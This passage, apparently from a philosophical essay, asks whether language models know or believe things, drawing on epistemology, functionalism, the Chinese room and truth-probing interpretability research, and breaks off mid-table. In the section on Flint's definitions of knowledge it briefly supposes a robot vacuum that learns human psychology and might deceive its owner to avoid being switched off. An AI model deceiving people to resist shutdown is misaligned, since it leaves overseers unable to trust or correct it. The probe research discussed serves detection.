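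Williamson argues that knowledge has effects of its own. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows there is a diamond in it, even though every hour adds to the risk of being caught. Suppose instead that he had only a true belief that the diamond was in the house, because someone had told him it was under the bed when it was in a drawer. He would probably have looked under the bed, decided there was no diamond and left. Similarly, a coding agent that knows from a failed test that a program has a bug will keep searching after finding no bug in one file, but an agent that believes there is a bug only because a mistaken comment places it in that file may stop.

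The burglar example shows that knowledge can predict persistence better than true belief does, but it does not show that the difference is due to knowledge. A burglar with excellent but misleading evidence of a diamond would also search all night, though he would not know there was one. His belief, like that of the burglar who knows, doesn't depend on the diamond being in any one place. An investigator who can examine what a belief rests on can use that to predict persistence. Someone who cannot may still find "knows" the most useful word, because what people know usually has this kind of support.

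Ramsey sentences can accommodate much of Williamson's view, because Lewis's method does not require us to build knowledge out of belief. A theory could give belief, desire and knowledge a variable each, and include the principles that people believe what they know and that what they know is true. But Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is what that person knows. The toy theory included the principle that evidence for p tends to cause belief that p, without defining "evidence". If Williamson is right, that principle brings knowledge into the definition of belief, so we can't define belief first and add knowledge afterward. A functionalist could avoid this by describing evidence in other terms, such as the signals that reach a system's sensors.

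### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks what people use the concept of knowledge for. People need true beliefs but cannot check everything themselves, so they need to recognize others who are likely to be right. Craig argues that the concept developed from this need. A good informant on some matter is likely to be right about it and shows this in a way an inquirer can detect. Over time, people began to apply the concept to anyone who would suit inquirers in general, including people whom nobody present can recognize as reliable.

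On this account, whether a chatbot knows who the mayor is depends partly on its other answers. If it names mayors with equal confidence whether it is right or wrong, users can't tell which answers to trust. It would be a better informant if it expressed more confidence when it was more likely to be right, even if it got no more answers right.

A Ramsey sentence can include the principle about informants by mentioning inquirers and their needs. But Craig wanted his account to explain why people have the concept of knowledge, not to define it, and a good explanation need not settle every case.

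*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's statements by a similar standard without attributing knowledge or belief to the model. The confidence of each statement should match the system's evidence. If a chatbot without access to tracking data says that a package will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unjustified, whatever is happening inside it. This is a sensible way to evaluate answers, but it still raises questions about the system, because somebody has to decide what evidence a chatbot has when the relevant text was in its training data but not in its prompt.

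The principle about action makes knowledge depend on circumstances in another way. In Weatherson's *Knowledge* (2024), a person can lose knowledge when the odds are long, meaning that acting on the belief would risk a lot to gain a little. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that Ortega is still mayor, and someone offers it a bet that pays $1 if it is right and costs $1,000 if it is wrong. The bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01 on average, so the agent should decline. If agents may act on whatever they know, this agent does not know that Ortega is mayor while it is considering the bet. The stakes need not be high, since Weatherson thinks people often lose knowledge when checking would be trivially easy. A Ramsey sentence could include the agent's options, but then the agent could know something in one conversation and not in the next, with no change in its evidence.

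### Five definitions applied to language models

Researchers who test what language models know usually use a simpler standard. They give a model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and credit it with knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. But a model that answers "Berlin" may answer "Hamburg" when someone rewords the sentence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts 1 and 2 as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

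| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes p and can give a rationale for it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
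| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive accuracy | p and the relevant things that follow from it are probably true, and the model probably believes them | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The third definition comes from Williamson but omits his requirement that people know only truths, so the respondents who rejected it were not rejecting his view. The second definition cites Nozick, who is better known for his condition about what someone would believe if p were false.

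Fierro and colleagues used some of the definitions to judge whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024, knew that platypuses are mammals. Its answers included that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The researchers concluded that by the first definition the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. By the last definition it did, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. It also met the standard for justified true belief, since it could explain step by step why an egg-laying animal can be a mammal.

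The contradiction depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as a claim about every mammal, but people say that birds fly while knowing that penguins are birds that cannot fly. The true-belief definition is also far too strict if taken literally, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The researchers accept that a real test would use a sample of those consequences. The test for justification is weak because an explanation that a model gives on request may be correct without being the reason for its original answer.

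For justified belief, the researchers also suggest tracing the answer to training text that clearly supports it. For intellectual virtue, they suggest checking whether the network distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones, or whether it recalled an answer rather than guessing it. The two definitions with the broadest support therefore concern how a belief came about, whereas a fill-in-the-blank test shows only whether the answer is right.

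The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More respondents thought that language models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. Few denied that nonhuman entities in general can know things. The survey had 105 respondents, recruited mainly through mailing lists and personal contacts. Only about 38 were computer scientists, so a single answer changes their percentages by almost three points.

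### Knowledge that a chatbot states but does not use

Someone who knows a rule can normally act on it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots never act on the rules they know. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. One chatbot agreed that it should comply with special requests from users, but when Broersen asked it to stop responding, it replied. He attributes knowledge to chatbots in the sense that people attribute it to texts, but denies that their behavior is based on this knowledge.

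Broersen contrasts chatbots with the knowledge-based systems of earlier AI research. Those systems consult their stored knowledge to choose what to do, so different knowledge would probably have led to different behavior. He argues that a chatbot's statements match its behavior only because both come from human authors whose own statements and behavior match. To show that the two are independent in a chatbot, he imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would state the wrong rules while still playing legally. He concludes that more training can hide this disconnect but not remove it.

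The thought experiment shows at most that training on such texts could separate what a model states from what it does, not that training on ordinary texts does so. In ordinary texts the rules and the games agree, so a network might predict them better by using the same internal states for both. Broersen replies that token prediction provides no mechanism for this, but that assumes we can infer what the trained network does from its training objective, the error Millière and Buckner warn against. A chatbot can also write out the rules before it moves, which puts them in its context window. Someone could then change one of the rules and see whether the moves change.

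The philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge suggests looking inside the network for a single state that explains all the behavior a rule describes. Roughly, a system tacitly knows the rule if it has such a state. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in this sense. If one state in a model led it both to recite the rule for knights and to move knights legally, Broersen's claim would be false for that rule.

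The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguish instrumental knowledge, which is the ability to perform tasks, from worldly knowledge, which is the kind people have and draws on models of things and their causes. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge and think these systems may have some worldly knowledge too, since producing appropriate outputs may require them to infer the structure of a task, and that structure may reflect real causes. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models.

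The distinction is useful even to someone who shares this objection, because the two kinds of knowledge support different predictions. A system with only instrumental knowledge of chess may fail when the task changes, for example if someone asks it to explain why a move is illegal. A system that also represents the pieces and how they move should be able to use that information in both tasks. In practice, many cases may fall between these two.

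### Defining knowledge by physics

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that people could use to find out what a system knows without asking it. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns a great deal about human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off, but could not rely on its answers if it was trying to deceive people. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) therefore looked for a way to tell, from physical facts alone, whether a region of space is accumulating knowledge. He tried several definitions and found a counterexample to each.

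On the simplest definition, a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to resemble its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map of a coast on it. This definition leaves out a computer that stores the same map, because the zeros and ones look nothing like the coast.

Another definition uses mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another. Suppose an object is in one of eight boxes, each equally likely. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions. If a note lists four boxes that include the right one, two questions are enough, so the note and the object's location share one bit of mutual information. This measure does not depend on how the information is stored, but it counts far too much as knowledge. Light reflected from the Earth leaves tiny traces on a rock in orbit, so by this measure the rock knows an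 enormous amount about human affairs. Flint then tried counting only information stored in digital form, as in a computer's memory. By that standard, a computer that merely records everything it sees knows more than a person who forgets the details but understands what happened.

Flint's last definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), measures knowledge by its effect on action. He imagines a go-kart whose computer detects a right-hand bend and prepares to turn. If we suddenly replaced the bend with a left-hand one, the kart would drive worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start. A simpler kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, would do equally well either way, even if it also recorded everything on a hard drive. The first kart is prepared for a particular state of the world, and Flint suggests measuring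 its knowledge by how much worse this preparation would make it drive in other states. His counterexample is a crew that draws an accurate map of a coastline before their ship sinks. Nobody ever acts on the map, but it seems wrong to say that the crew accumulated no knowledge.

A role definition can account for the ship, because a role consists of what a state tends to do, and a tendency can exist without ever showing itself. The map would have guided the captain if the captain had consulted it. Hetherington, in *Knowledge as Potential for Action*, similarly argues that all knowledge is knowledge of how to act. But too many things have this potential. The simpler kart's recordings could also guide it around the course if someone added a program to interpret them. We therefore need to ask what the system can do with the information using the equipment it already has, and how much more processing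 the information would need. This is why the vacuum cleaner's videos of its owners are less worrying than a model of their psychology.

Even this would not separate knowledge from belief. A kart that had mistaken a right-hand bend for a left-hand one would be committed too, but it would not know which way the road turned. Flint expects a system's commitment to match the actual world if its way of accumulating knowledge is well designed, but his measure does not require a match. An investigator has to look at the road as well as the kart to check whether the commitment matches.

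### Whether models know things and therefore believe them

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject as too simple what they call the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that language models know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it, so the models have beliefs. They object that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

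The premise that knowing something involves believing it can also be challenged. People say "I don't believe it, I know it", as if they couldn't do both. *Knowledge and Belief* compares this to a man who denies that his wife is the woman he lives with. She is, but describing her that way would mislead people by leaving out that they are married. A better objection is that someone may learn terrible news from wholly reliable witnesses, and so know it, yet be unable to believe it. One could reply that she does believe it but can't accept it emotionally, or that she doesn't yet know it. Most philosophers keep the premise.

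If the premise is true, the argument cannot persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion. Whatever knows p also believes p, so the probability that a model knows p cannot be higher than the probability that it believes p:

P(the model knows p) ≤ P(the model believes p)

Someone who is 30% confident that a model believes that Paris is the capital of France can be at most 30% confident that it knows this. Correct answers from the model might raise both figures, but then they are direct evidence of belief, and arguing from knowledge adds nothing. The argument from knowledge to belief looks persuasive because "know" also has a weaker sense, in which a system knows whatever people can reliably learn from it. In that sense, the premise that the model knows this is true, but knowing does not imply believing.

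Hofweber and colleagues start instead from the idea that a false belief is defective. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, you make no mistake by imagining that you are, but you do make one by believing it. The states of a network trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that better than a true one. They therefore conclude that such networks generally have no beliefs, even if the networks represent the world. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, which may give the network's states the further purpose of being true, so fine-tuned models might well have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true.

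This argument makes belief depend on history, whereas Lewis's definition makes it depend on what states do now. Suppose two networks have identical weights, one because developers fine-tuned it for truthfulness and the other by chance during training. On this argument, perhaps only the first has beliefs, although both give the same answers and would guide an agent in the same way. Such a coincidence is very unlikely, and in practice fine-tuning for truthfulness usually changes what a model does. If a model starts to rely more on accurate sources and to withdraw claims when given good evidence against them, those changes are evidence that some of its states play the belief role, whatever those states are supposed to do.

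## Whether belief requires consciousness or meaning of the system's own

The argument from role assumes that we can describe what a belief does without mentioning consciousness. Some philosophers think that such a description leaves out what makes a belief about anything in the first place. They could argue as follows:

1. A state represents something only through its link to conscious experience.
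2. A belief represents something.
3. So a system without experience has no beliefs.

### Representation and experience

The first premise comes from the theory of phenomenal intentionality. "Intentionality" is the philosophical word for aboutness, such as a thought's being about Paris. According to the theory, some experiences are about things just because of what it is like to have them. Anyone who has the visual experience of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, with no need for further causes or interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) explains that most defenders also think all other intentionality derives at least partly from such experiences, while a few think there is no other intentionality.

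John Searle based his argument for the theory on the way thoughts present their objects. Superman is Clark Kent, but thinking of him as Superman is different from thinking of him as Clark Kent. Searle claimed that no facts about unconscious causes and effects could account for this difference, and concluded that an unconscious state could present its object in a particular way only by being a disposition to produce conscious thoughts. A functionalist can reply that the two ways of thinking do have different causes and effects. Someone who believes that Superman can fly, but not that Clark Kent can, will shout for Superman when a plane is falling and ignore Clark Kent standing nearby.

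Other defenders argue that a thought's causes and effects don't fully determine its content. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a state that responds to one responds to the other. Saul Kripke gave an example from arithmetic, "quus", which works like "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both "plus" and "quus". Phenomenal intentionality theorists say that thinking of rabbits is a different experience from thinking of rabbit parts, and that this difference settles which one a person has in mind.

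Their solution requires abstract thoughts to have distinctive experiences of their own, beyond inner speech and mental images, and many critics report no such experiences when they examine their thoughts. A functionalist could instead appeal to naturalness, as in the reply to Newman, since adding is more natural than quus. Failing that, a functionalist could accept some indefiniteness, since a state that is indefinite between rabbits and rabbit parts is still not about Paris.

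### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Five minutes ago you believed that monkeys like bananas, although you were probably not thinking about monkeys. According to the encyclopedia, nobody is known to claim that such a standing belief is itself an experience. Defenders of the theory explain standing beliefs in several ways, with different consequences for machines.

| Defender | What a standing belief is | Could a system without experience have one? |
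|---|---|---|
| Galen Strawson | A disposition to have conscious thoughts, with no content of its own | No |
| Searle | A disposition to have conscious thoughts, which gives it content | No |
| Uriah Kriegel | A state to which a perfectly rational, fully informed interpreter would ascribe content | Yes, if the interpreter would ascribe content to its states |

On Kriegel's account, the experience that matters belongs to a possible interpreter. The argument against machine belief therefore needs a stronger first premise, that a state represents only through the system's *own* experience. Strawson's account is a problem for the second premise, because it implies that nearly all the beliefs people hold represent nothing. Strawson can still deny that a machine without conscious thoughts has beliefs, but he has to do so directly, not by arguing that its states fail to represent.

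Christopher Peacocke argues, against accounts like Searle's, that conscious thoughts can be a poor guide to belief. A man might sincerely think that women are as able as men but consistently treat them as less able. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs. Here people seem to attribute a belief because of what a state does.

*Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a "nonstarter" because so much intentionality is unconscious. This is too quick, given the accounts in the table. More importantly for AI, some defenders concede that the unconscious states psychologists study, such as those that process grammar, have functional roles and track things in the world, and that treating them as representations can be useful. They deny only that these states are really about anything. An engineer who wants to know whether a state in a network tracks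 the truth and guides action could therefore get the same answer from the theory's defenders and its critics.

The encyclopedia also presents the theory as a claim only about states that actually exist, so even if it held for all people and animals, a machine might be the first exception. In *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, Bourget (2010) defends the stronger claim that every possible state whose content does not derive from something else is an experience. Even this claim allows for machines whose states have derived content.

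Adam Pautz argues that experience helps determine what is rational, since seeing rain gives a person a reason to believe that it is raining. If standards of rationality help determine belief, as Lewis holds, then so does experience. A functionalist can answer by describing evidence as signals from sensors, as in the weather station. The two sides then disagree about whether a system that responds accurately to signals it does not experience is rational or merely reliable.

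### Feelings in the profile of belief

Someone could reject the theory of phenomenal intentionality and still think that feelings are part of believing. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A person who believes this tends to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them, and to feel revolted at the sight of them. On his view, having the belief is having enough of this pattern. He suggests that Lewis's method could in principle eliminate all the words for the thoughts in the pattern, leaving only tendencies to act and to feel. A definition that uses a Ramsey sentence can therefore still include consciousness, because "feels revolted" can be one of the O-terms.

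Schwitzgebel argues that we want to know what people believe partly because we care how they feel. Before buying a friend dungarees for her birthday, for example, you would like to know whether they will delight her. He adds that we would hesitate to say someone finds dungarees hideous if she avoids them but feels delighted on seeing them, or has no reaction except an experience of hearing a trumpet. He thinks people's intuitions probably diverge about a being that acts normally but feels nothing at all.

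The case of delight shows that contrary feelings count against a belief, but not that a lack of feeling does. Delight is a sign of the opposite opinion, and a system that feels nothing gives no such sign. The example also helps Schwitzgebel because finding something hideous is partly a matter of feeling. It is harder to say what a nurse must feel to believe that the pills are in the second drawer. She would be surprised to find the drawer empty, but much of surprise consists of stopping, looking again and asking who moved the pills, all of which a robot could do.

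*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a general difficulty in deciding what belief requires. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe, but we cannot find out by observing more humans whether this discomfort is part of belief or only accompanies it in humans.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* implies that a system with no experience but all the other dispositions that go with belief is at best an in-between believer, meaning that it is not quite right either to attribute the belief to it or to deny it. Lewis allows some platitudes to go unsatisfied, which could lead to a different verdict. If two of ten principles mention feeling, a system without experience can still satisfy the other eight, which would be enough under either of the thresholds considered earlier. The argument from role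 could therefore survive with a weaker premise, that a system can satisfy enough of the belief role without being conscious. Schwitzgebel has "no strong objection" to defending a purely behavioral account on practical grounds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that few theories of belief require any experience to accompany it.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument against thinking machines concerns meaning. In 1980 he imagined himself shut in a room with a set of rules in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules to work out which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand any of the conversation. A computer also follows rules about the form of symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

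Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that if he memorized the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

For a functionalist about belief, whether the room believes anything depends on what the rules are like. If they simply match each conversation to a stock reply, the room is Block's lookup-table machine and believes nothing. But if they have Searle record what the questioners tell him and combine it with earlier records, so that changing one record affects many later answers, some of the room's states would do part of what beliefs do. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would no more count against them than a single neuron's ignorance counts against a person's beliefs. If he memorizes the rules and records, his body contains two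 sets of records, and the Chinese set does not guide what he does for his own purposes.

Someone who defines belief by its role can therefore accept that Searle does not understand Chinese without concluding that the system has no beliefs. The definition does not settle Searle's further claim that the symbols mean something only to the Chinese speakers outside the room. Functionalists can say which content best fits a state's causes and effects, but they hoped to postpone the question of whether the state has that content in its own right. If belief requires the state to have meaning of its own, playing the role is not enough and the argument's first premise is false.

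Making a system conscious would not obviously give it meaning of its own. Searle is conscious in the Chinese room, but he still cannot read the characters. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses a similar case about copying hieroglyphs to argue that consciousness would not give a model such meaning.

### Learning words from other words

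A more specific complaint is that text alone cannot connect words to things. The idea behind it is old. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aristotle's remark that "the soul never thinks without an image". Goldstein and Levinstein, who try to refute the complaint, express it by asking how a model could understand prompts about the external world if its only inputs are strings of text.

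Lederman and Mahowald review several answers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that a model cannot learn these intentions without perceiving the things speakers have in mind. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning consists in relations among concepts, and that models represent these relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because their community's use of the name goes back to him. They see the issue as whether a model belongs to that community.

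Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both kinds of reply. They argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right about meaning, their conclusion is not independent evidence against beliefs, because whether a model has intentions is nearly as controversial as whether it has beliefs. Someone who thinks that some of a model's states play the roles of belief and intention will reject their second premise.

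A role definition can answer much of the complaint about text, because a connection to things is partly causal. When a town elects a new mayor, people write about it, and a chatbot that searches the web changes its answer. A person who has never visited the town learns who the mayor is in much the same way. The connection depends on what other people see and write, so it is less direct and harder to check, though cameras or robot arms can make it more direct. But this answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that no causal connection, however direct, gives a symbol meaning of its own.

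### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald approach the dispute through what models write. They first defend comparing models to a printing press, whose products have only derivative meaning. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still refer to him, because the name on them comes from the biographer's use of it. But if a program that printed words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would mean no more than the same shapes blown into sand by the wind.

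Language models can write intelligible sentences that nobody has written before because their training text was intelligible. If developers had trained them on gibberish, the models would presumably produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning, because its words come from earlier uses and their intelligible combination comes from the patterns in human text.

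New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could also draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, but they did not test this.

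They then consider whether human intentions could supply the reference:

| Whose intentions | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | Models without this training probably manage the task too |
| The developers | The same model could come from a team that wanted only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user | The same prompt could come from a random process |
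| The reader | A reader can also find meaning in marks that the wind made |

They find the appeal to readers the most promising, and Lewis's detective example suggests another reply. The detective's listeners understood "X" because he introduced it in a story whose other words they knew. "Marion Starlight" could similarly name whoever best fits the surrounding description. The model would inherit the other words, and the practice of introducing names this way, from human text. This reply may explain how the name refers without attributing any beliefs to the model, but it does not explain how the model answers new questions about Starlight correctly, if it does. A state that kept the name tied to Robespierre through many such questions would play part of the role of a belief.

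Lederman and Mahowald move from names to beliefs through interpretationism, since attributing beliefs and intentions to the model would explain the new names well. They argue that even someone with only some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have beliefs. The effect may be small. Suppose Ana gives interpretationism a probability of 0.2. If it is true, the new names raise her probability that the model has beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is false, her probability stays at 0.1. Overall, it rises from

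0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Lederman and Mahowald say that functionalists should also count the names as some evidence. But for functionalists, the strength of that evidence depends on what produces the names.

### Keeping the word or replacing it

One way to leave consciousness and meaning open is to hold that the ordinary word "belief" requires neither. Lewis's definition requires neither if no indispensable platitude mentions experience or requires a state to have meaning of its own. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a related position, which distinguishes undemanding mental states, such as belief and desire, from demanding ones, such as conscious experience. They argue that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence about what "belief" means, although further facts can defeat a particular attribution. Their example of a defeated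 attribution is one made by someone taken in by a first conversation with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which mostly turned users' statements back into questions.

People also attribute consciousness to chatbots, so the common practice of attributing beliefs to them cannot show that belief requires little. To support that claim, Grzankowski and colleagues rely on accounts such as Fodor's, which require meaning and causal powers but not experience. They do not claim that Fodor's account is true of human belief, only that it is plausible. One objection is that it is trivial to say a model has "beliefs in Fodor's sense", since anyone can define a sense in which anything has beliefs. They answer that what they call "F-belief" is a real mental kind, leaner than human belief, and not an arbitrary list of conditions. But if human belief requires more, F-belief is a different state with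 a similar name, and their position comes close to adopting a new term.

Schwitzgebel does adopt one. A language model has the belief* that p if it

- consistently says that p when someone asks,
- often says so when p is relevant to something else,
- rarely denies p or claims not to know,
- draws the obvious conclusions from p, and
- keeps doing all this until it receives contrary evidence.

In March 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron two different atomic numbers, and ended by saying cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that it had no belief* on the matter, but that models of the time probably had the belief* that Paris is the capital of France.

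Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. He defines it as interpretationists define belief, but he offers the definition only as the meaning of a new word. People have quasi-beliefs too, since others can interpret their behavior.

### ELIZA and the charge of cheapness

In a passage that the blogger Congdon quotes, Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, so the term doesn't capture an obvious difference between ELIZA and a modern model.

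Whether ELIZA has a quasi-belief depends on how much behavior the interpretation has to fit. If a user types, "My sister lives in Lyon," ELIZA can ask about the sister, as a curious person would, but it could not say which country she lives in or suggest a train to visit her. It has no belief* that she lives in Lyon, because it draws no conclusions from what the user said. It has the quasi-belief only if the interpretation has to fit a few friendly exchanges and doesn't have to predict these other responses. Researchers who use either term therefore need to say which responses they tested.

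Attributing a belief* can still be useful for prediction, even though it requires little of the system. If a nursing robot has the belief* that the pills are in the second drawer, it will go there even after someone has secretly moved them. Schwitzgebel compares this attribution to saying that a glass broke because it was fragile, which is informative although it does not describe the structure of the glass. Explaining the robot's behavior by a belief* is shallower than explaining it by a belief in Lewis's sense, because it does not identify an internal state that sent the robot to the drawer. The explanation is also empty if the trip to the drawer is the only evidence for the belief*.

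A new term is safer than "belief" when readers disagree about consciousness, since they can accept the result without accepting a theory of belief. But it leaves open whether the model believes anything, and anyone who accuses a model of lying in the traditional sense still has to answer that question. Keeping "belief" allows an answer, but only for readers who accept that playing the role of a belief is enough to be one.

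### Feeling and moral standing

Suppose a chatbot meets every condition for believing that its developer will shut it down tomorrow. A person with that sort of belief about their own future would probably be terrified, but it does not follow that the chatbot is afraid, because the link between belief and fear comes from observing creatures that feel. An investigator who left experience out of the definition of belief in order to attribute one to the chatbot cannot then use that belief to conclude that the chatbot feels something, or that it feels nothing.

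A chatbot's own reports of feelings provide little evidence that it has them. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that training to predict text does not rule out beliefs, but they treat reports of experience differently. The training text contains many people's descriptions of their feelings, which plausibly explains why a model produces similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

Conclusions about moral standing need a further premise, such as that anything with desires has interests that others should respect. Someone might defend this premise for certain kinds of desire, whether or not they involve feeling. But if quasi-desires were enough, we would owe moral consideration to a robot vacuum cleaner.

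## Looking inside a network for the state that plays the belief role

Premise 3 of the argument from role is that a given system has a state that plays the belief role. This claim is unusually easy to investigate in neural networks. Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain's activity, but engineers can read every number in a network, change any of them and run the same input again. It is still hard to know which numbers matter, because each token of a sentence has a list of thousands of numbers at every layer, and none is labeled "belief".

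### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from these lists of numbers. To look for truth, researchers run a model on many sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and save the model's internal activity at some layer. The probe receives this activity and each sentence's true or false label, but not the sentence itself. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts the weights to make these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

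Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and training produced the score

s = 1.5h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The probe's probability that a sentence is true is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). A sentence with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 has a score of 1.5 and so a probability of 0.82. The researchers then test the probe on sentences they left out of its training. If it does well, the activity carries information that separates true sentences of this kind from false ones.

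A probe may find information in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activity may have merely preserved the list of moves, and the probes may have learned enough of the rules to compute the board from it. Or the model may have tracked the board in one set of numbers while the probes relied on another.

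Li and colleagues settled this by editing the activity to represent a different color on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when those moves were illegal on the real one. In the two-number example, an intervention might set h₁ to 0, which lowers the score to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. If the model then treats the sentence as false, it was using what the probe found, but if its answers stay the same, it wasn't.

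Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle for deciding what a state represents. Information principles are based on what the state correlates with, and use principles are based on what it causes. The belief role includes both the correlations and the effects, but a probe by itself provides evidence only about the correlations.

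### Early probes for truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to train a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a question's "yes" and "no" answers cannot both be right. The probe assigns a probability p⁺ to the activity when the model reads the question with the answer "yes", and p⁻ when it reads the question with "no". Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over many questions:

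(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Researchers don't need to know the right answers to use the method, so it seemed able to reveal what a model takes to be true even on questions where people don't know the truth.

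Properties other than truth also behave this way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of being believed by most Westerners. If most Westerners believe a statement, they mostly disbelieve its negation, so a probe that tracked Western opinion would score about as well as one that tracked truth.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had meanwhile trained probes on labeled sentences without negations. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not fix this. The method of Burns and colleagues was also fragile when the wording included negations.

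Later work explains and partly repairs the failure. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models, and could edit a model's activity to change whether it treated a statement as true. Bürger and colleagues then found two directions in the activity. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Their idealized values are as follows.

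| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 |
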